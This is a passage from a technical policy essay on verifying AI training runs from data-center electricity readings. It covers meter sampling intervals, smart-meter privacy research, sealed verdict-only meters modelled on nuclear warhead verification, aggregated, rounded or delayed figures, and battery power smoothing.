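However, only the random part of a meter's error can hide a pattern in its readings. A meter that always reads 0.2 percent too high leaves the pattern intact. As Kimpson and colleagues point out in their paper on covert compute, random errors average out the longer the verifier watches. If each one-minute reading had an independent random error of 200 kilowatts, 90 days of readings would measure a perfectly regular swing to within about 2 kilowatts, and the 180-kilowatt remainder would be obvious. With fifteen-minute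 readings, the uncertainty would be about 6 kilowatts, which would make a 12-kilowatt swing hard to find among thousands of possible frequencies.

Training steps are unlikely to be that regular. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the random variation in their simulated steps spreads a 1-hertz line over about 0.06 hertz. One-minute readings can show only frequencies below 0.008 hertz. After aliasing, the line would cover that whole range several times over and look like noise, so even a very long record probably wouldn't reveal the step rate. If the steps were much more regular than in the simulation, a line might appear, but about 120 different step rates between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz would produce the same line.

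Long records are a bigger risk when a slow pattern repeats at fixed times. Suppose a run saves its model every hour on the hour, and each save lowers one fifteen-minute reading by 2 percent. Ordinary variation of 3 percent would hide any single save. But a competitor could average a week's 168 readings from the same quarter of each hour. If the variation is independent from one reading to the next, averaging would reduce it to about 0.2 percent, and the dip would be easy to see.

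### What smart meters show about longer intervals

Nobody seems to have tested how much detail is lost from a real AI data center's data as the interval between readings grows. Researchers have tested this for homes, because household smart meters raise a similar problem. The supplier needs the readings, but they can also show what people own and when they use it.

In *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, Eibl and Engel (2015) studied methods that detect appliances from sudden changes in a home's power. According to *Review of Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2018), they found that detection gets much worse once the interval between readings exceeds half the time an appliance stays on. If the same rule applied to a training step that is busy for 0.7 seconds, the limit would be 0.35 seconds. That is close to the half-second window in the simulations, although the two methods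 work differently.

Appliances that run for a long time remain visible in coarser data. Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) tested 11 classifiers on 13 kinds of appliance in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*. Going from one-minute to thirty-minute readings lowered the average score by almost 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For kettles, the best classifier lost about 0.2. Water heaters, which in France usually run for hours at high power, were among the easiest appliances to find even with thirty-minute readings. By analogy, coarse readings from an AI site are more likely to reveal a whole training run than the individual steps within it.

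*The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) tests much coarser readings. It uses one week of readings at a time, at intervals from fifteen minutes to seven days, to predict eight facts about each of 1,208 Austrian households, such as whether more than two people lived there. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. For household size, the score was 0.57 with fifteen-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. Scores mostly declined as the interval grew from two hours to a day, then leveled off. For heat pumps, apartments and large homes, the best classifier's score fell from about 0.65 with fifteen-minute readings to 0.36 with the coarsest.

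Lengthening the interval therefore improves privacy in steps rather than steadily. An hour protected these households hardly better than fifteen minutes, and a week hardly better than a day. The useful gains came when the interval exceeded the duration of something people do. At an AI site, the corresponding durations would be those of a training step, a save, a stop and a whole run. If so, moving from one-minute to five-minute readings would help hide saves, and moving from fifteen minutes to a day would hide most individual stops. Neither change would hide the size of the site, just as a coarse reading still gives some indication of the size of a home.

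The comparison with homes is imperfect. Radovanovic and colleagues could train their classifiers on hundreds of households whose owners had answered a questionnaire, and a competitor has nothing like that for data centers. But a site with one huge training run is a bit like a house with one appliance, and *Enhancing User Privacy by Preprocessing* notes that separating loads works significantly better when fewer appliances share a meter.

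### Why no interval solves the problem

A verifier can hide the step rate by choosing a longer interval between readings, but then it can't use the step rate to recognize training. The tracker for facility meters needs at least two readings a second, and a competitor with those readings could look for the step rate too. One-minute or fifteen-minute averages hide the step rate and still let the verifier confirm energy use and duration, but the verifier can't tell from them whether a month at full power was training or inference.

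Coarse readings still give weaker hints about the workload, because a training run lacks the daily rhythm of services for users. But processing documents in bulk would also produce a steady load, and a site that trains at night and serves users by day would look like an ordinary service.

Encrypting the readings doesn't help either, because the verifier might also misuse them. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (2018) makes the same point about electricity suppliers, which customers have to treat as both legitimate recipients and possible snoops. It lists data centers among the businesses whose power profiles may reveal sensitive information to competitors. An operator that wants to pass a check for training without revealing its step rate therefore needs something between the meter and the verifier.

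### A sealed meter that reports a verdict

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. They need to measure a country's warheads to verify that it is dismantling real ones, but the measurements could reveal how to build a warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual solution, an information barrier. This is an electronic or software layer that hides the measurements and shows the inspector only whether the object passed or failed.

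Some barriers are much simpler. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes one from New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, under which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical characteristics. The nearest equivalent for electricity is a meter that can only add up energy and show one total a day. It needs no secret processing, and the operator only has to be sure that it keeps no finer record.

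Detecting training would require a more complicated device. It might read a site's power 20 times a second, run the tracker inside a sealed box and turn on a red or green light once a day. Over 90 days it would take about 155 million readings and give the verifier 90 results. Those results could still show when a large run began and ended, but not its step rate.

The box could also compare the readings with recordings of permitted work, as Kimpson's November 2026 study of declared workloads did for one chip. Warhead inspectors call such a reference a template. They compare each object with a "golden copy" they know to be genuine, such as one from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. The template would have to stay inside the box because it contains the details the operator wants to protect.

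*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that such a check should catch deliberate fakes, recognize genuine objects and avoid collecting sensitive information. A sealed meter would do well on the third goal but is weak at distinguishing prohibited training from permitted work. A cap on training would still allow smaller runs, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker would detect those too. Judging a run's size would also require energy readings, which are ambiguous.

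The verifier also can no longer use the data to investigate an alarm. An analyst with the raw readings might notice that a line came from the cooling plant or from regular batches of inference. If the verifier sees only a red light, it has to ask the operator for an explanation or send inspectors, and either could expose more than the readings would have.

Both sides would have to trust the box. The operator needs to know that it doesn't secretly store or transmit the readings. The verifier needs to know that it measures the right cable and that nobody has rigged the light to stay green. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* addresses this with a prototype that selects and counts signals without any digital logic, firmware or programmable part, which leaves far fewer places to hide something.

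A training detector would be difficult to build that way. The simplest analog version would measure how strongly power fluctuates near 1 hertz, but in the model Kimpson and colleagues use, inference fluctuates more strongly in that band than training does. A detector would instead have to track the narrow peak that training produces in the power spectrum, which practically requires a processor. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research. They also expect that analyzing sensor data will require separate computer clusters that both sides can physically secure.

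### Totals across sites

An operator could instead report one figure for all its sites. A competitor would then find it hard to tell which site was training models or how often any cluster failed.

The verifier would also lose a great deal by seeing only a total across sites. Suppose an operator has ten sites that draw 100 megawatts each. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s would account for about 5 percent of the total, little more than the normal variation in cooling load. The total couldn't rule out such a run, because the sites would use enough energy in 90 days for about 20 of them. Totals work better for small operators whose sites together draw less power than a prohibited run would need.

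The readings have to be coarse before anyone adds them together, because adding up fast readings doesn't provide the same protection. Runs with different step rates produce separate lines in the combined power, and in the simulations the tracker detected every run even when training used only a fifth of the AI power.

If the operator adds up the readings from its sites, the verifier must trust the operator's arithmetic, but an outside agency doing the addition would see each site's readings. *DREAM* (2012) proposes a system for households in which meters send protected readings to an aggregator every 1 to 30 minutes. The system assumes tamper-resistant meters that can store secret keys and do the cryptography. Data centers would therefore need a trusted device at every site, although a simpler one than a sealed training detector.

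### Delayed and rounded figures

Delaying the readings preserves their detail but makes the verifier wait. If daily totals arrive 30 days late, a third of a 90-day run is over before the verifier sees its first day. *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Data Release for Smart Meters* (2019) warns of a similar problem when household meters report less often, since the supplier may notice critical events too late. The delay protects the operator only against uses that depend on timing. If the readings came out after the model did, a competitor could no longer use the start of a run to predict the release, but it could still calculate utilization.

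Rounding works well for daily totals. If a 100-megawatt site rounds each day's 2,400 megawatt-hours to the nearest 100, the error is at most 2 percent a day. Over 90 days the errors largely cancel out, to about 0.1 percent of the total, so the verifier loses almost no accuracy. If a training run uses the whole site, a ten-minute stop lowers the day's total by only about 13 megawatt-hours, which rounding would usually hide. But Llama 3's training run averaged eight or nine interruptions a day. If each lasted ten minutes, together they would lower the daily total by about one rounding step, so a competitor could still estimate average downtime from many days of data.

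Rounding hides much less in fast readings. A 30-megawatt swing is still visible in figures rounded to the nearest 5 megawatts. Much coarser rounding might hide the swing in some readings, but random fluctuations would push the power back and forth across the rounding boundary, so an analyst could recover part of the pattern from a long record.

With either method, one side has to trust how the original figures are handled. If the operator rounds or delays them, the verifier has to trust that the results are accurate. If the verifier's meter does this internally, the operator has to trust the meter not to release the originals, but the meter does little more than add, round and delay readings, so both sides can inspect it.

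### Batteries and power smoothing

Operators have a separate reason to smooth out the swings that training causes in their power draw. In an example from Jensen and colleagues, a training run on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while exchanging data. Generators can't follow changes that fast, and Jensen and colleagues say some new data centers have failed to get approval because of such swings. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites recommendations to limit the size and frequency of oscillations as a condition for connecting to the grid.

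In *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing*, Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (2026) simulate one solution. A supercapacitor, which charges and discharges very quickly, handles most of the fast swings, and a 40-megawatt battery handles slower ones. The simulated site's demand varied between about 75 and 160 megawatts, but its draw from the grid mostly stayed between 120 and 130. A 20-megawatt oscillation at 0.5 hertz, representing synchronized training, shrank to less than 1 megawatt.

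Jensen and colleagues put the storage in the rack. When rack power in their 10-kilowatt prototype suddenly drops by 80 percent, batteries absorb the difference and grid power declines gradually over tens of seconds. Their control equation makes grid power follow rack power with a first-order lag, as coolant temperature does. If the grid allowed changes of at most 10 percent of rated power per second, the time constant would be 10 seconds. Grid power would then show about 1.6 percent of the swing in a one-second cycle, 10 percent in a 6.1-second cycle and 33 percent in a 22-second cycle.

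A fast meter might still detect the swing that remains after storage smooths the load. With one-second steps, about 480 kilowatts of a 30-megawatt swing would remain. The tracker uses relative strength, so smoothing that weakens nearby frequencies by similar amounts leaves the spectral line nearly as prominent as before, until noise from the meter or the cooling plant covers it. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested the tracker behind real storage. Storage large enough to flatten the load completely would remove the signal.

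Even then, the verifier would still have the energy total and the run's duration, because storage only shifts energy by seconds or minutes. Large site batteries could also partly hide short stops in the fifteen-minute readings. Some operators smooth power by giving the chips extra work during the low-power part of each step, which raises the total. Filling every dip at a site that alternates between 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds would raise its energy use by about 10 percent, and someone who estimated utilization from the total would underestimate it.

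The verifier could recover the signal by adding a meter between the storage and the chips, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest. They point out that a meter on the storage itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the storage is in the racks, as in Jensen and colleagues' design, the meters have to go there too. There could be thousands of them, each close enough to the chips to pick up more detail than a facility meter does. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes rack storage as the most developed way to smooth power at the level of individual devices, so verifiers should expect to encounter it. They would need wiring plans and inspections to be sure they had found all the storage.

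Smoothing the load with storage also protects an operator's privacy from everyone outside the site. *Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Smart Electricity Metering Systems* (2018) studies home batteries and evaluates them partly by how many jumps of 50 watts or more the supplier can still see. A data center could do the same on a much larger scale. The utility would see a nearly flat load, the verifier would get rounded daily totals, and a sealed meter on the chips' side of the storage would report once a day whether it had detected a large training run. This would expose much less than giving the verifier fast readings, but it depends on a sealed training detector that nobody seems to have built yet.
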